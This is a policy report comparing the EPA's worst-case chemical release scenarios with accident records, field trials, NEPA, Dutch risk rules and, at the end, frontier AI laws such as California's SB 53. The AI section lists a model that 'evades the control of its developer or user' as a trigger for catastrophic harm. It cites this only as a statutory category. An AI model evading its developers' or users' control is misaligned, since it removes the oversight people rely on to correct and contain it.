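Industry groups told the EPA that the 2024 information duties were costly, duplicated other laws, lacked evidence of effectiveness and could help terrorists or hackers. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin also made the security argument in March 2025, saying that the 2024 rule had "ignored recommendations from national security experts". This argument can apply even to facts that are already public. The EPA said in 2019 that information collected in one place might reveal a facility's weaknesses more fully than the same facts scattered across several sources.

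The EPA and Department of Justice pointed out in 2000 that one successful attack on a chemical plant could do more harm than many accidents. Disclosure could therefore cause more harm than it prevents, even if it made an attack only slightly more likely. But judging whether it would requires some estimate of how much more likely an attack would become, and the department based its conclusion on general trends in terrorism and criminals' interest in weapons of mass destruction.

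Past attacks offer little support for the argument. In its 2026 proposal, the EPA says it knows of no new data linking the disclosure of sensitive program information to crime or intentional chemical releases. It cites a 2021 study by Iaiani and colleagues, who found records of 84 intentional acts against chemical and petrochemical sites. Their database records no terrorist event in North America's process industries since the 1970s, excluding transportation and pipelines.

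This record can't show that publishing the scenarios would be safe, because the government has restricted them for most of that period. The absence of attacks could mean that terrorists aren't interested in chemical plants or that the restrictions have worked. The data tool doesn't show this either, because it was online for only about 13 months and never included the scenarios. It is better evidence about the kind of information the 2026 proposal would publish.

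Community groups argue that residents, workers and firefighters need to know what hazards they might face. The Coalition cites an EPA estimate that 177 million Americans live in at least one worst-case zone. That figure shows how many people have a reason to ask about a facility, not how many are in danger. The Coalition also argues that replacing the dangerous chemical is the most reliable security measure, because a plant without it is no longer much of a target.

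One often-cited example is the 2013 explosion at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, which killed 15 people, 12 of them first responders. The Texas Lawbook's *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC* (2026) says the explosion showed that vital information about hazardous materials was not always reaching the people who needed it. But wider access to the release scenarios would not have warned the firefighters about the ammonium nitrate that exploded, because that chemical isn't on the EPA's list for this program.

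Some evidence suggests that information helps the public prepare. The EPA cites a 2020 review by Carter, Drury and Amlôt and a 2025 update, both of which found that education before an emergency improved people's knowledge and their intention to act. The reviews covered public education for chemical, radiological and other mass-casualty emergencies, so they support telling neighbors what to do in a release more than showing them a distance and a population figure.

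The claim that disclosure makes companies safer has weaker support. The EPA's finding in 2000 was a prediction, and the fact sheet that summarizes it gives no example of a facility that cut or replaced a chemical because the public had seen its scenario. The effect is plausible, because a company that halves the size of its largest chlorine vessel can show its neighbors a smaller worst-case circle. But the company gains little goodwill if the neighbors must make an appointment, travel to a federal office and copy the figures by hand.

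Much of the conflict comes from treating access as a national question. An attacker choosing among thousands of plants would gain the most from a complete list, while a resident mainly needs the scenarios for a few plants nearby. The 2000 rules already allow local agencies to show residents those scenarios. Requiring them to do so would probably improve safety more, and with less security risk, than publishing the whole database, though it would not help in places where the planning committee has stopped working.

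## How the scenarios compare with accidents and field tests

A release scenario can mislead if its calculated distance is too long or too short, or if it leaves out the substance that does the damage or a cause, such as a flood, that breaks several vessels or disables the equipment meant to limit a release. Evidence about distance comes mainly from chlorine experiments and railway accidents, and evidence about omissions from individual disasters. Accident statistics cover many more facilities, but the EPA's totals don't compare each release with the scenario its operator had filed.

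### What facilities reported at first

James Belke of the EPA analyzed the first risk management plans in *Chemical Accident Risks in U.S. Industry* (2000). The median worst-case distance was about 1.6 miles for toxic substances and 0.4 miles for flammable ones. The worst-case circle, which has a facility's worst-case distance as its radius, held a median of about 1,500 people for toxic substances and 15 for flammable ones. The EPA counted 123 facilities with more than a million people inside the circle.

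The typical filing was therefore much less alarming than the examples that dominated the debate about publishing the scenarios. It also partly reflected the method, because the EPA's table gives every one-ton chlorine container in the same terrain the same distance. Thousands of similar sites would therefore report the same few distances however well they were run.

The same plans contained five years of accident history. *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry* (Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues, 2003) combined the accident and worst-case data, and *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer and Lowe, 2007) examined the accident histories again after a decade of reporting. Both studies depend on what facilities chose to report about themselves.

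### The dispute over the decline in accidents

In its 2026 proposal, the EPA counts 147 reportable accidents among 12,396 facilities in 2014 and 81 among 11,510 facilities in 2023. It concludes that many facilities covered by the 2024 rule already had successful prevention programs. The number of accidents fell by 45 percent, but the number of facilities also fell, so the accident rate dropped by 41 percent, from 11.9 to 7.0 per thousand facilities.

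The proposal also gives 147 and 81 as the totals for Program 3 facilities alone. Both statements can be true only if no other facility had a reportable accident in either year, which seems unlikely, so one of them is probably wrong.

The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff and appointees, disputed the agency's conclusion. Its *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) argued that figures for 2014 to 2023 can't show whether the 2024 rule is effective or necessary, because they predate the rule's main duties. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (2026) also objected to using the earlier decline as a reason to weaken the rule.

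The objection is right about effectiveness. The EPA writes that recent data have not shown the 2024 requirements reducing accidents, but facilities don't have to meet most of them until May 2027, so no data could have shown it yet. The objection is weaker on whether new rules are needed, because if accidents were already falling under the older ones, that is some reason to doubt it. The decline doesn't establish why accidents fell, however. It also began well before 2014. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) cited the EPA's 2019 finding that annual accidents fell by more than half between 2004 and 2017, and that 90 percent of facilities had none to report.

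The Network also cites the EPA's count of 335 accidents with offsite impacts between 2014 and 2023. These impacts include evacuations, orders to shelter indoors, and property and environmental damage as well as deaths and injuries. The Network says about 27 percent of reportable accidents have such impacts, but in the proposal, 27 percent is the share of the 335 accidents that happened at 662 refineries and chemical plants subject to the strictest safer-technology duties. The Network's figure may still be about right. If the yearly number of reportable accidents fell evenly from 147 to 81, there were about 1,140 in the decade, and 335 would be 29 percent of them.

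The 662 plants make up about 6 percent of all facilities but had more than four times that share of the offsite accidents. The EPA stresses that most of the offsite accidents happened at other facilities. Both points are correct, but the first matters more if the aim is to find the most dangerous plants, and the second if the aim is to prevent the most accidents.

Roughly 12,000 facilities have about 34 accidents a year with offsite effects, so an average facility would have one about every 350 years, even counting accidents with only minor effects. A site's own five-year accident history will therefore usually be empty and is little help to the operator in choosing a release scenario.

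### The Jack Rabbit chlorine trials

Accident reports rarely include measurements of the gas cloud, because nobody has instruments in place when a tank breaks. The US government therefore deliberately released chlorine in two series of trials, called Jack Rabbit, at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in the Utah desert. Hanna (2016) describes the design of the first series and the first half of the second. *Dense gas dispersion model development and testing for the Jack Rabbit II* describes the end of the second series, which included the full discharge of a 20-ton road tanker.

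| Series | Releases | Setting | Farthest measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Rabbit I (2010) | Ten releases of 1 or 2 tons of chlorine or ammonia | A hollow 2 meters deep and 50 meters across, mostly in light wind | 500 meters |
| Jack Rabbit II (2015) | Five releases of 5 to 9 tons of chlorine | A mock town made of shipping containers, in moderate wind | 11 kilometers |
| Jack Rabbit II (2016) | Four releases of up to 20 tons of chlorine | Flat desert | 11 kilometers |

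The chlorine was a pressurized liquid, as it is in railcars and water plant containers. In most trials, it shot downward out of the tank, hit the ground and spread as a cold, dense cloud.

*Results of comparisons of the predictions of 17 dense gas dispersion models* (Mazzola, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) tested how well existing models predict such clouds. Scientists in seven countries ran the models using the same release rates and weather. The study compared the models' predictions with the highest concentration measured at each distance, from 0.2 to 11 kilometers downwind, in three of the trials.

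The predictions were generally within a factor of two of the measurements. The models tended to overestimate the cloud's width, with a median prediction about 50 percent above the measured width. Five or six models did consistently better than the rest. But for any given distance, the highest prediction was roughly 30 times the lowest.

An error in concentration produces a smaller error in distance. Hanna plotted the Jack Rabbit I measurements alongside those from a trial at Lyme Bay in England in the 1920s, in which a ship released 5 to 10 tons of chlorine over the sea. Beyond about 200 meters, both sets of measurements fall along a single line, with concentration inversely proportional to the square of the distance. By that relation, doubling the concentration at every point lengthens the distance to the endpoint by about 40 percent. A 30-fold spread in concentration corresponds to a five-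 to sixfold spread in distance, but to a 30-fold spread in the area of the circle and the number of people counted inside it.

The same relation supports the shape of the EPA's chlorine table. If concentration is proportional to the release rate and falls with the square of the distance, the distance to a fixed concentration grows with the square root of the release rate, almost exactly as in the EPA's equation. However, the measurements do not support the EPA's differences between gases. The EPA's distance for phosgene is about six times that for chlorine, while the relation predicts only about three times.

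The trials don't test the worst-case distances, because the instruments weren't placed far enough away. The worst-case distance for one ton of chlorine at a rural site is 3.0 miles, about ten times the range of the measurements in Jack Rabbit I. For the 20-ton tanker, the equation gives about 13 miles, but the farthest instruments were just under 7 miles away. The 2015 trials also took place in stronger wind than the rule prescribes.

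The field tests are a better test of alternative releases. If typical weather shortens the tanker's distance to a fifth, as it did for the one-ton container, it would be between 2 and 3 miles, well within the range of the instruments. A comparison at that range could help show whether the EPA's alternative table or the models that give distances seven times as long are more accurate for chlorine. Mazzola and colleagues tested models rather than lookup tables, and their results make the longer distances harder to dismiss, but only for bare, flat ground.

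Chlorine reacts with soil and plants, and the bare ground of the Utah desert has little for it to react with. Mazzola and colleagues expect much greater chlorine losses at a site with vegetation or soil rich in organic matter. According to the slides in *Jack Rabbit II* (2016), wet soil of this kind could remove up to half of a 2-ton release within 20 meters. By the square-root relation, losing half the chlorine would shorten the distance by about 30 percent.

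The Jack Rabbit I tests also showed that some of the liquid chlorine erupted violently after it reached the ground, especially when the jet struck a surface. Planners had not known about this hazard. In light wind, the cold cloud resisted mixing and lingered in low-lying areas near the tank. The EPA's worst case includes neither effect. Lingering gas would increase the danger near the source and slow the chlorine's movement downwind, so a calculation that assumes all of it leaves within 10 minutes could understate harm at the fence and overstate it miles away.

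### Graniteville, and why so few people died

At about 2:40 a.m. on January 6, 2005, a freight train ran through a misaligned switch in Graniteville, South Carolina, and hit a parked train. A railcar carrying 90 tons of chlorine broke open and lost around 60 tons. Nine people died from the gas, most of them workers at a textile mill beside the track. About 550 people went to hospitals, which admitted 75 of them, and the authorities evacuated about 5,400 people from within a mile of the crash.

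The accident fell outside the EPA's program, which covers only stationary sources. If the same car had been connected to a plant for unloading, the worst-case scenario would have been the loss of all 90 tons. The EPA's chlorine equation would put the endpoint about 13 miles away in urban terrain and beyond the 25-mile reporting limit in open country.

The endpoint, about 3 parts per million, is far below a lethal concentration, so those distances are not comparable with the area in which people died. A fairer comparison uses a higher concentration and the amount that escaped. For the 60 tons that escaped, the equation gives endpoint distances of 11 miles in urban terrain and 22 miles in open country. If concentration falls with the square of distance, it would be a hundred times higher, about 300 parts per million, at one-tenth of those distances, or 1.1 and 2.2 miles. Chlorine can kill at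 that concentration, but the deaths at Graniteville occurred within a few hundred meters of the railcar.

More detailed models have the same problem. Six widely used dispersion models gave fairly similar predictions for Graniteville and two other chlorine releases from railcars, at Macdona, Texas, and Festus, Missouri. No one measured the early, heavy part of any of these releases, so the predictions for it can't be checked directly. But *Chlorine and Anhydrous Ammonia Concentrations Observed and Simulated* explains that the predicted concentrations imply many more casualties, over a wider area, than anyone observed, if the accepted relation between concentration and injury is correct.

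It lists several possible reasons:

- The accepted relation may overstate how much harm a given exposure to chlorine does.
- Chemical reactions, rain, soil and vegetation may remove much of the chlorine before it reaches people.
- The release rate and the behavior of the droplets in the cloud are uncertain.
- The cold, dense cloud may stay around the source instead of moving straight downwind.

Removal of chlorine from the cloud would have to be very large to explain the gap alone, since removing nine-tenths of the chlorine shortens the distance by only two-thirds. A mistake about toxicity would have different implications for the EPA's rule, because the predicted distance to a given concentration could be right while the predicted harm at that distance was wrong. The models performed well at Jack Rabbit II, which suggests that spreading over flat ground is not the main problem. The error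 could still lie in the release itself, the removal of chlorine as the cloud travels, or the effects on people, and the casualty figures alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

Time of day may also have mattered. Most residents were asleep indoors, where the gas reaches people more slowly, but the mill beside the track was running a night shift. The same cloud near a school on a weekday afternoon could have killed a different number of people.

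The Festus accident matches the EPA's scenarios more closely because it happened at a plant in the program. In August 2002, a transfer hose broke while workers were unloading a chlorine railcar. The automatic shutoff valves failed to close properly, and about 48,000 pounds of chlorine escaped over nearly three hours. Sixty-three people sought medical attention, but nobody died.

The rule's list of alternative releases begins with a broken hose, so it covers this kind of accident. But the rule also lets operators assume that active mitigation, such as shutoff valves, will work, and this can make a scenario much too small. The average release rate at Festus was about 270 pounds per minute. If an operator assumed that the valves would close within a minute, only 270 pounds would escape, and the EPA's method would spread that over 10 minutes to give a rate of 27 pounds per minute. The rule permits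 this scenario, but it would have understated the release rate by nine-tenths and the amount of chlorine released by more than 99 percent.

### The explosion at West, Texas

The scenarios filed for the fertilizer depot in West, Texas, did not cover the chemical that exploded there. They covered anhydrous ammonia, which is on the EPA's list, but the West Fertilizer Company also stored ammonium nitrate, which is not. On April 17, 2013, a fire in the wooden building that held the ammonium nitrate caused about 30 tons of it to explode, killing 15 people and injuring more than 200.

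The company had filed a risk management plan, and the Dallas Morning News reported its contents the day after the explosion. The plan covered up to 54,000 pounds of ammonia. Its worst case was a 10-minute release of ammonia gas, and its alternative scenario was a leak from a broken transfer hose. It listed no risk of fire or explosion.

| | Filed worst case | Filed alternative release | What happened |
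|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | Ammonia | Ammonia | Ammonium nitrate |
| Event | Tank empties in 10 minutes | Transfer hose breaks | Fire, then explosion |
| Danger to the public | Toxic gas | Toxic gas | Blast and debris |

The rule required nothing else, because the only chemical hazards it covers are those of listed substances held above their thresholds in a regulated process, as the EPA restates in a footnote to the 2026 proposal. An operator could follow every instruction about wind, temperature and vessel size and still produce a plan that did not mention the depot's most destructive hazard.

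A longer distance would not have corrected this, because the steps that protect people from a gas cloud differ from those that protect them from a blast. Staying indoors with the windows shut can help against ammonia, whereas people near burning ammonium nitrate need to leave the area. Judged by distance alone, the scenario would seem cautious. If one tank held the full 54,000 pounds of ammonia, the EPA's method would give a rural distance of about 4 miles, far beyond the area that the explosion damaged.

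The EPA's method would have worked reasonably well if the substance had been on the list. Texas's fire marshal estimated that the explosion was equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 pounds of TNT. For that weight, the guidance's equation for vapor clouds gives a distance of about 0.2 miles, or a little over 1,000 feet, to a blast pressure of 1 psi. The blast wrecked an apartment building, a nursing home and a school within that distance. Some of the damage extended farther, which the 1 psi endpoint allows for.

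A worst-case scenario for ammonium nitrate would not have depended on the cause of the fire, which remains in dispute. Federal investigators said in 2016 that someone had set the fire deliberately, while the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, did not determine a cause.

### Storms and fires that spread

Operators calculate the worst-case distance without considering what causes the release, so overlooking a cause doesn't necessarily make the distance wrong. If a hurricane breaks a plant's largest chlorine tank and nothing else, the operator has already calculated the result. A cause matters more if it breaks several vessels at once, disables mitigation that the operator counted on, or prevents people from responding.

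Natural disasters can do all of these. Safety specialists call the resulting accidents "Natech," short for natural hazards triggering technological accidents. The Network warns that floods and storms strain local communications and emergency services just when several plants may need them. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, has urged the EPA to require protections against such accidents, including backup power and safer shutdown procedures. In 2017, flooding from Hurricane Harvey cut the main and backup power at the Arkema chemical plant in Crosby, Texas. Without refrigeration, organic peroxides warmed up and burned over several days. Those chemicals weren't on the EPA's list either, so the plant's scenarios left out both the fire and the flooding that led to it.

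A hazard can also spread within a site. In 2018, debris from an explosion at the Husky Energy refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, punctured an asphalt tank, and the asphalt caught fire. The debris missed a tank of highly toxic hydrogen fluoride that was closer to the blast, about 150 feet away. According to the Environmental Protection Network, the accident caused over $550 million in damage, and a hole in the hydrogen fluoride tank could have sent a toxic cloud over the city.

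The loss of the hydrogen fluoride tank would fit the EPA's definition of a worst case, so the refinery's analysis could have given the right distance for the release that almost happened. But it would not have shown how an explosion in another unit could make that release more likely, or covered a toxic cloud and a large fire at the same time, when firefighters would have been in the path of the gas. A separate study of the site's layout can find such problems, and the Network wants the EPA to keep the 2024 instruction for operators to consider it.

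The EPA says it knows of no accident at one refinery or chemical plant that caused a release at another nearby, and it calls its earlier statements about such "knock-on" releases flawed. The Husky accident doesn't contradict this, because it all happened on one site. But the EPA accepts that communities near dense clusters of these plants have had more frequent accidents and more offsite impacts. Even if no accident spreads between plants, a community near several of them can face a higher total risk, which a separate circle for each plant doesn't show.

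### Have the scenarios reduced accidents?

The fall in accidents doesn't show whether the scenarios prevented accidents, because facilities in Programs 2 and 3 had the same deadline for their scenarios and for starting their prevention programs. If a plant had fewer leaks after 1999, better maintenance, more training or the worst-case calculation may have been the reason. Older equipment may also have gone out of use, and some facilities left the program. Because the deadline applied nationwide, no similar group of facilities did everything except the scenarios.

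Even comparisons between states have been inconclusive. In 2019, the EPA found that places with their own versions of a safer-technology requirement did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole. It reversed its position in 2022 after hearing from New Jersey, which has such a program. The relevant industries there had only zero to two accidents a year, too few for meaningful conclusions. The effect of a calculation on a company's decisions will be even harder to detect than the effect of a direct requirement to consider safer technology.

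Damage costs don't solve the problem, because a few disasters account for most of them. The EPA looked at 43 refineries that use hydrogen fluoride for alkylation and found that six of them accounted for 89 percent of the group's accident costs over ten years. One explosion more or less could reverse the apparent trend. The totals are also incomplete. The Office of Senator Booker cites average damage of $540.2 million a year from chemical accidents, a figure that excludes health risks, lost property value and evacuation costs.

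Researchers could more easily find out whether the scenarios changed what companies store. Each plan records the quantity released in the worst case, so they could compare successive plans to see whether facilities with large populations inside their circles moved to smaller vessels sooner than similar facilities with few neighbors. They would still have to separate the effect of the scenario from the effect of having many neighbors, since a company beside a town has other reasons to be careful. They would also need to trace facilities that left the program, because a water plant that gave up chlorine altogether no longer files a plan.

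## How other safety laws prescribe accident scenarios

The EPA's rule for chemical releases into the air specifies most of the worst-case scenario in advance and does not consider its likelihood. US rules for environmental reviews, by contrast, once required a worst-case analysis without saying how to do one. Dutch law prescribes the accident scenarios, their frequencies and the software used to calculate the risk, and it limits that risk. A newer EPA rule on spills into water defines its worst case in a single phrase, and the agency recently gave facilities three more years to determine how that definition applies to them.

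### The worst-case analysis in US environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 makes federal agencies study the effects of major projects before approving them and publish the findings in an environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, wrote the regulations for these statements in 1978. Under one of them, an agency that lacked information about a project's possible harms had to obtain it unless the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how. In those cases, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it then went ahead, its statement had to analyze the worst case and say how likely that case was. For a proposed oil port, that could mean analyzing the loss of a tanker's entire cargo.

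The requirement therefore applied only when an agency lacked important information. In 1985, a federal appeals court held that an agency did not have to prepare a worst case if it had obtained the information it needed. A chemical plant, by contrast, must calculate one however well it understands its process. Yost (1983), who had led the drafting of the CEQ requirement as the council's general counsel, defended it as simple and meant for rare but important circumstances.

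Agencies had trouble with the worst-case requirement because the regulation set no limit on how extreme a worst case should be. In 1983, CEQ proposed guidance that would require agencies to analyze a harm only if its probability passed some threshold. Critics answered that this would weaken the study of unlikely disasters, and CEQ withdrew the guidance the next year. CEQ (1985) then proposed dropping the requirement because it was concerned that courts were using it to push agencies beyond the "rule of reason", which excuses them from discussing remote and highly speculative consequences.

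CEQ mainly objected that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case' by adding an additional variable". Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, told CEQ that the requirement had no link to the disciplines dealing with uncertainty. He was therefore not surprised that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". CEQ also complained that lawsuits forced agencies to spend time on analyses that decision-makers did not find useful.

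CEQ (1986) replaced the requirement on April 25 of that year. An agency that could not obtain the information now had to do four things:

- state that the information was incomplete or unavailable;
- explain why it mattered;
- summarize the credible scientific evidence, including responsible opposing views;
- evaluate the possible harms with methods that scientists generally accept.

Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, provided that the analysis was supported by credible evidence and not based on pure conjecture. The new text no longer required them to state how likely a harm was, although CEQ encouraged them to do so when they had reliable figures.

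The objection that a worst case can always be made worse by adding variables is much weaker against the EPA's air rule. The rule limits a plant's worst case to a release from one vessel under a prescribed wind, so nobody can add a second tank or an earthquake. CEQ could hardly have written such limits, because its regulation covered every kind of federal project. It declined even to name a general method, such as risk assessment, reasoning that the gaps in information varied too widely and that scientific advances might soon make any method it chose outdated.

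### What the Supreme Court decided in Methow Valley

A case about a planned ski resort in Washington State raised the question of whether agencies still had to analyze the worst case after CEQ withdrew its regulation in 1986. The Forest Service had predicted that the local mule deer would lose 5 to 10 percent of their summer range to the resort. Development outside the resort could also disturb the herd's winter range and migration routes. Opponents sued, and the appeals court ordered a worst-case analysis of the effects on the deer. It reasoned that the regulation had only written down what courts already required under the Act, so the requirement remained after the regulation was withdrawn.

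The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Court found that earlier cases had required agencies to describe possible harms despite uncertainty, but not to analyze a worst case. It also accepted CEQ's reasons for the change, including the concern that highly speculative harms would distort decisions. It concluded that NEPA itself does not require a worst-case analysis, though the old regulation may have been a permissible way to apply the Act.

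The Court also held that NEPA does not require an agency to carry out measures that would reduce the harm. A worst-case analysis could therefore have embarrassed the Forest Service or changed its mind, but it could not by itself have blocked the resort.

The 1986 text is no longer in force either, because CEQ removed its NEPA regulations in 2025 and left agencies to follow their own procedures. The Court's reading of the Act does not depend on those regulations.

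### How the Netherlands weighs accidents by their frequency

Dutch law regulates the risk around a chemical site as well as the reach of an accident. *Wat is een QRA* (2009), from the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM), explains that in a quantitative risk assessment the analyst considers both the chance and the effects of each accident. The analyst enters the site's tanks, pipes, pumps and other equipment into a computer program and assigns each a few standard accidents. A storage tank at atmospheric pressure has three: the tank bursts at once, it loses its whole contents in 10 minutes, or it leaks through a hole 10 millimeters across.

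The current rules leave the analyst little freedom. RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), a note on the method's scope and limits, explains that the law prescribes both a calculation manual and a program called Safeti-NL. Analysts may not use other software or replace the manual's failure frequencies with their own. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat van 10 december 2024* (2024) updated both, and version 9.2 of the program has been mandatory since 2025. The result still depends on the site's own equipment, because the manual's basic module, RIVM's *Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Module I* (2020), requires the calculation to match the real situation as fixed in the permit or local plan.

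The main result is the yearly chance that an accident at the site would kill a person who stood outdoors at a given spot, unprotected, day and night. This chance may not exceed one in a million for any one activity. To find it, the analyst multiplies the frequency of each accident by the chance that it would kill someone at that spot, then adds the products:

individual risk = sum of (frequency of accident × chance of death at the spot)

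Suppose a house stands half a mile from the diked tank of 20,000 pounds of bromine at a rural site. The figures below are invented for illustration. The chance of death takes into account the chance that the wind blows toward the house.

| Accident | Frequency (per million years) | Chance of death at the house | Risk (deaths per million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank bursts at once | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
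| Tank empties in 10 minutes | 5 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Leak through a 10-millimeter hole | 100 | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.55 |

The total is about half the limit, so the house could stay. Under the EPA's method, the same tank has a worst-case distance of 2.7 miles, and the house is well within it. That distance would be the same whether such tanks fail once in a century or once in a million years. The EPA's result shows that bromine could reach the family, but not whether the danger is large enough to matter, and the air rule sets no limit to judge it against.

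The total risk also depends on the number of tanks. Ten such tanks at the same distance from the house would bring it to 5.5 in a million, more than five times the Dutch limit, while the EPA's worst case would still be the loss of one tank. Adding up the risks partly solves the problem of the warehouse with 500 cylinders, but a fire that bursts many cylinders at once has to be included in the calculation as a separate accident.

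Planners apply the limit by drawing a contour through all the points where the risk equals one in a million a year, then using it to decide what may stand near the site. In *Kwantitatieve Risicoanalyse (QRA)*, an analysis of the Hoogvliet distribution center under an earlier decree, the contour stayed inside the site's boundary, so the site met the limit. Planners also have to consider group risk, the chance that one accident kills ten or more people.

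The Dutch rules also require "attention areas", which show how far a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could reach. The calculation includes any effect with a frequency of at least 10⁻²⁰ a year, a threshold that RIVM calls arbitrary and chose so that no accident would be excluded. These areas are similar to the EPA's distances, which have no probability attached, so Dutch planners see results both with and without probabilities.

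### How much Dutch results depend on the analyst

The Netherlands prescribes the software because analysts' results differed. Dutch authorities first standardized the calculations in 1994 and published detailed guidelines, known as the Purple Book, in 1999. In 2001, an RIVM comparison found that consultancies still reached different results even with this guidance. The government then sought a single program for everyone and made Safeti-NL compulsory in 2008. It wanted to reduce the differences between analysts and have experts debate the method once, nationally, instead of over every local permit.

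The EPA instead let operators pick their own dispersion models, even though the choice of model can greatly change the size of the worst-case circle. The Dutch approach removes this source of variation, though analysts must still make and justify choices where the manual offers options or does not cover a situation. Its uniform results can still be wrong because, as RIVM warns, the models are based on a limited number of experiments, often small ones with few substances, and assume flat ground without obstacles.

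The failure frequencies have a similar weakness. The EPA left probability out partly because site-specific data were lacking, and the Dutch method gets around this by using the same frequencies at every site. A neglected tank and a well-kept one of the same type therefore have the same calculated chance of failing, much as they have the same worst case under the EPA's rule. The choice of frequencies can also change the result. If both kinds of major failure and the small leak were twice as frequent in the bromine example, the risk would be 1.1 in a million and the house would be too close.

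Some real dangers do not appear in the total at all:

- Sabotage and terrorism, because their likelihood is hard to estimate and changes with world politics. The EPA's worst case covers a sabotaged tank as well as a corroded one.
- Injuries and delayed deaths, such as those from cancer. The method counts only deaths within two or three weeks, whereas the EPA's endpoint marks the edge of serious injury.
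- Anything a release does after its first 30 minutes, because the method assumes that someone will have closed a valve or covered the pool by then. RIVM is now examining the basis for this assumption. At Festus, Missouri, chlorine escaped for nearly three hours.

A legally prescribed method can also fall behind the science for a time. RIVM publishes new versions of the method as researchers learn more about toxicity or the spread of heavy gases, but the ministry does not always require them immediately, because a longer calculated distance could disrupt existing land-use plans.

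### Worst-case discharges into water

The EPA has a separate rule for facilities whose chemicals could spill into rivers, lakes or the sea. *Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plans* (2024) requires a facility to plan its response to a worst-case discharge if such a spill could do substantial harm to the environment. The EPA's *Compliance Date Extension* (2026) defines a worst-case discharge as the largest foreseeable discharge in adverse weather conditions.

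According to the National Law Review (2026), a facility needs a plan if it meets three conditions. It must hold at least 1,000 times the reportable quantity of a listed substance (the amount whose release it would have to report), so the threshold is 100,000 pounds for a substance with a reportable quantity of 100 pounds. It must be within half a mile of navigable water or of something that leads there, such as a ditch. It must also meet at least one criterion for substantial harm.

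"Adverse weather" means something different in the water rule than in the air rule. The worst weather for a gas release is a calm night, but for a spill it may be a flood or a hurricane, so the water rule covers some natural disasters that the air scenarios leave out. A site that falls under both rules could have to plan for both kinds of weather.

A final rule that the EPA published on October 13, 2026, moves the deadline for facilities to submit their plans from June 1, 2027, to June 1, 2030. The rule takes effect on December 14. The agency cited the complexity of the program and its own lack of guidance and tools. A facility may have to model how a spill would cross land and then travel through water, sometimes just to learn whether it needs a plan. The EPA has not yet identified models that can do this for all 296 substances. Under the air rule, by contrast, even a small waterworks can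 look up its distance in a table.

The October rule also removes references to climate change, such as rising seas and more frequent extreme weather. Facilities must still consider floods and storms that are relevant to their sites. The EPA argued that too much attention to climate hazards could direct planning toward "highly unlikely events, rather than foreseeable scenarios". CEQ's 1986 definition of "reasonably foreseeable", by contrast, expressly included catastrophes of low probability. A rule that relies on the word "foreseeable" therefore sets a probability threshold without giving a number, and a later administration can change that threshold without changing the definition of the worst case. More changes may follow, because the EPA has been reconsidering the 2024 rule since February 2026.

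### Fixed, discretionary and probability-weighted scenarios

Experience with CEQ and the water rule supports the EPA's decision to fix the main assumptions of its air scenarios. Without fixed assumptions, an agency or company doesn't know when its worst case is bad enough, and opponents can always ask for a worse one. Even a clear definition of the worst case is of little use without a method that ordinary facilities can apply.

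The Dutch example is a stronger challenge to the EPA's design because it shows that a regulator can include probability without data from each site, and can then set a limit on risk and account for every vessel. However, the result depends on national averages and a computer program that few residents could check, whereas anyone with the EPA's tables can follow the calculation from a ton of chlorine to a 3-mile circle. The Dutch method would have no failure frequencies to use for a technology without a record of failures, but a worst-case scenario would still need only a quantity and a way to calculate its effects.

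| Rule | Who chooses the accident | Are the assumptions fixed? | Does probability count? | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA air rule, worst case | The rule | Mostly, but the operator may choose the model | No | Whether a process can qualify for Program 1 |
| EPA air rule, alternative release | The operator | Few of them | Only in that it must be more likely than the worst case | Nothing directly; it informs emergency planning |
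| NEPA worst case (1978–1986) | The federal agency | No | The agency had to indicate it | Nothing directly; it informed the decision on the project |
| Dutch risk assessment | The prescribed manual | Yes, including the software | Yes, through standard failure frequencies | Whether the site meets the risk limit, and what may stand nearby |
| Clean Water Act discharge | The facility, within the EPA's definition | Adverse weather, but no model yet for all substances | Only through the word "foreseeable" | Whether the facility needs a response plan, and what it must prepare for |

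## What AI laws and developers' frameworks require of risk scenarios

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require companies to assess how their most capable AI models could contribute to a catastrophe. None of them prescribes a worst case the way the EPA does for a chlorine tank. The EU's code of practice requires developers to write risk scenarios but lets them decide the contents, and the three state laws don't require written scenarios.

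These rules apply to frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. The states define the term by the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Most duties to assess catastrophic risk apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

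### How much harm counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to large-scale harm in a single incident. The catastrophic-harm threshold for people is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". For property, it is damage or loss of "more than one billion dollars ($1,000,000,000)". Either is enough, provided that the model does one of three things:

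- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template.

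| Law | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage or loss | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "more than 50 people" | "more than one billion dollars ($1,000,000,000)" | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | "more than fifty people" | "more than one billion dollars" | January 1, 2027 |
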